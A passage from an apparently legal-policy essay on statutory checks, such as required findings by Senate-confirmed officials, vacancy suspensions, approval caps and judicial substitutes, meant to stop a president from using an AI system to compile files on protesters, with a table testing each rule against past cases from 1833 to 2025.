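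The gap is bigger for the protest order, because Congress would approve the system and not each use of it. A system approved for criminal investigations in May could receive the protest order in June. Congress could make the attorney general's finding a condition of approval, and O'Keefe suggests that breaking a condition could void the approval altogether. But the finding would then depend on an official the president can dismiss. Having Congress vote on individual files would not solve this, because its members would then be deciding which citizens to investigate.

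### The vice president

The vice president is elected, and the president can't dismiss him from that office. He could approve or reject each request for files, as he usually would for nuclear orders under the Union of Concerned Scientists' proposal.

Roberts's view that a president could remove a vice president from an additional executive role is only a limited threat to this idea. Justice Sotomayor observed that such a removal would leave the early commission a member short, because the president couldn't appoint another vice president. If only the vice president could approve files, removal would leave nobody to approve them. The president would do better to ask a court to strike down the requirement, so Congress should provide that the ban on files survives if the court does so.

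The strongest objection is that vice presidents have political ties to the president. Presidential candidates choose their running mates, and vice presidents usually depend on the president's support for their own ambitions. In 1833 the vice president was Martin Van Buren, Jackson's ally and chosen successor. In 2004 Vice President Dick Cheney was pressing for the surveillance program. The country had no vice president on the day Bork dismissed Cox, because Spiro Agnew had resigned ten days earlier. The best counterexample is Mike Pence, who refused in January 2021 to reject electoral votes as Trump wanted.

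### A body like the Federal Reserve

Federal Reserve governors serve long terms, and *Cook* upheld the law that lets presidents remove them only for cause. If Congress gave five approving officials the same terms and protection, a president might appoint only one or two of them. This would do the most to fix the scheme's weakness, which is that the person asking for approval chooses the approvers.

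Copying the Federal Reserve's structure to protect these officials from removal would probably fail in court. The Congressional Research Service (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's 2025 description of the Federal Reserve as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity". The law firm Jones Day (2026) says it remains unclear how much executive power even the Federal Reserve may hold. Imitating the structure more closely wouldn't help much. Private stockholders chose the directors of the First Bank of the United States, and the president could remove only 5 of the Second Bank's 25 directors. Few people would want private stockholders to decide whom the government may investigate.

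Federal judges are harder to replace because a president can't dismiss them, and they already approve searches and wiretaps. But they normally hear only the government's side of such requests. They also decide whether the evidence meets a legal standard, so they couldn't refuse a lawful request because they thought it unwise.

### The past cases

The table shows how each rule might have changed each case if the law had also required one named official's signature. "Block" means the president probably wouldn't have got the signature. "Delay" and "publicity" mean the rule would have caused only delay or publicity. The 2025 column concerns Comey's indictment, which Halligan obtained shortly before the time limit ran out.

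| Rule | 1833, bank deposits | 1973, Cox | 2004, surveillance | 2021, Georgia letter | 2025, Comey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate confirmation to any post | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Possible block |
| Confirmation to that post, no acting officials | Delay | Delay | No effect | Block | Block |
| 60-day suspension | Delay | Probable block | No effect | Block | Block |
| Notice to Congress | No effect | No effect | Publicity | Publicity | No effect |
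| A second department | Delay | Unclear | No effect | Unclear | Unclear |
| Bipartisan quorum and four votes of five | Probable block | Probable block | Unclear | Block | Probable block |
| No money during a vacancy | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Possible block |
| Act of Congress | Block | Block | Publicity, then probably approval with limits | Block | Unsuitable |
| Vice president | No effect | Block, as the office was vacant | No effect | Probable block | Probably no effect |
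| Body like the Federal Reserve | Probable block | Probable block | Unclear | Probable block | Probable block |

The 60-day suspension would have worked well in 2021 and 2025 because Trump had little time. He had 17 days left in office when he considered appointing Clark, and the time limit for charging Comey was days from expiring. In 1973 a suspension would have kept Cox in his job while the public reacted to Richardson's resignation. Jackson had been planning the withdrawal for months and would have waited until November.

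Excluding acting officials would have hindered Jackson more, because Taney moved the deposits before the Senate considered his nomination, which it later rejected. But senators might have accepted somebody else with the same views. Nixon would have had to wait until December, when the Senate confirmed a new attorney general. The rule wouldn't have saved the case against Eric Adams, because Attorney General Bondi, whom the Senate had confirmed, could have signed the motion to dismiss it herself.

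Hardly anything in the table would have helped in March 2004. Nobody dismissed an official or left an office vacant, and Bush's lawyers claimed that his constitutional power overrode any conflicting statute. A technical control would have been more useful than another legal condition.

The spending ban looks weaker in the table than it would be for AI, because withdrawing deposits or sending a letter costs almost nothing. An AI system that searches government records needs computers, staff and usually a supplier, and some of the people involved would have to break the law to keep it running.

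### A clause for the protest order

A short statute could combine the more promising rules. The weakest words are in italics.

A statute could bar federal employees and contractors from using an AI system to compile a file on a person in the United States unless two officials make written findings. The Attorney General would have to find that specific evidence shows the person committed a federal crime, and the head of the agency that collected the records would have to find that the search is limited to records needed to investigate that crime. Each official would have to be confirmed by the Senate to that office and make the finding personally. Acting officials could not make findings, and nobody could make both. After either office became vacant for any reason, nobody could make that office's finding until 60 days after a confirmed successor took office. The system would notify the Judiciary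 Committees of both chambers of each request, finding, refusal and vacancy within 24 hours, and no federal money could pay for a file that lacked either finding. The exception would expire after four years, or as soon as a court held any of its conditions invalid, but the ban would continue.

The clause doesn't mention the president, which helps it avoid the objection that his power depends on a subordinate. Paragraph (f) protects against the worst result in court, in which judges strike down the conditions but leave the power in place. It also requires the president to go back to Congress every four years.

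"Compile a file" is weak wording because a system could rank or score organizers, and officials could say the result is not a file. "Retrieve or combine records about a person" would be harder to avoid, but it would also cover ordinary work such as processing a benefit claim, so Congress would have to exempt many routine uses.

A lawyer could argue that attending a march where somebody broke a window is enough to count as "specific evidence." Congress could require evidence of the person's own conduct, apart from speech or attendance. "Federal crime" is probably the worst phrase in the clause. Gorsuch's opinion in *Slaughter* cites a scholar's estimate from the 1990s that prosecutors could enforce more than 300,000 federal regulations as crimes. An attorney general with that many options could find one to use against nearly anybody. Limiting the clause to felonies that involve violence or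 serious damage to property would remove most of them, but it would also exclude fraud and espionage cases, which would need their own rules.

An attorney general who must sign findings personally could still sign four hundred in an hour. The software could be set to accept at most twelve a day, about as many as an official could properly consider. The protest order would then take more than a month even with a willing attorney general, and the committees would receive notices throughout.

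### A hostile Senate

Any rule that stops approvals while an office is vacant lets the Senate disable the system by refusing to confirm anyone to that office. The Congressional Research Service notes that senators may be able to limit an agency's ability to act by withholding consent to nominees. Open Markets Institute's *Congress Fails to Fight as Trump Destroys Independence of Regulatory Agencies* urged senators to do this, and to block quorums where the law allows, if the Supreme Court ended the agencies' independence. According to Lau and colleagues' count of the November election results, Democrats will control the Senate from January 2027. They could then reject every nominee for attorney general for two years. Under such a rule, investigators with a good reason to use the system would be unable to.

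The risk grows with the number of approving offices. If each has a confirmed occupant 90 percent of the time, and vacancies are independent, two offices are both filled 81 percent of the time and all three are filled 73 percent. But vacancies cluster, especially when a new president takes office and most of the old cabinet leaves at once. The 60-day suspension would make that gap longer.

The Senate can remove an attorney general only through impeachment, so a president who keeps his confirmed attorney general still has someone who can approve files. That doesn't help a new president, or one whose attorney general dies, so the statute needs a substitute whom neither the president nor the Senate controls. While an office has no confirmed occupant, a federal judge could approve an individual file if the government shows probable cause to believe that the person committed the crime. Senators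 could then no longer block every file by refusing to confirm anyone. The president would have little reason to dismiss an attorney general in order to go to the judge, because probable cause would be at least as hard to show as the evidence the attorney general needs.

The substitute could also fail, because an AI system could prepare thousands of applications overnight, and judges who heard only the government's side might approve most of them. The daily limit should therefore apply to judges' approvals as well. Investigators could still work without the AI system, as they did before it existed, so a long vacancy would be more inconvenient than disastrous.

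This reasoning doesn't apply to the grid, where a vacancy could do harm within minutes. Acting officials should be able to approve emergency action there, with no 60-day suspension. Replacing those officials would do little to help a president carry out the protest order, as long as their credentials give access only to network controls and not to personal records.
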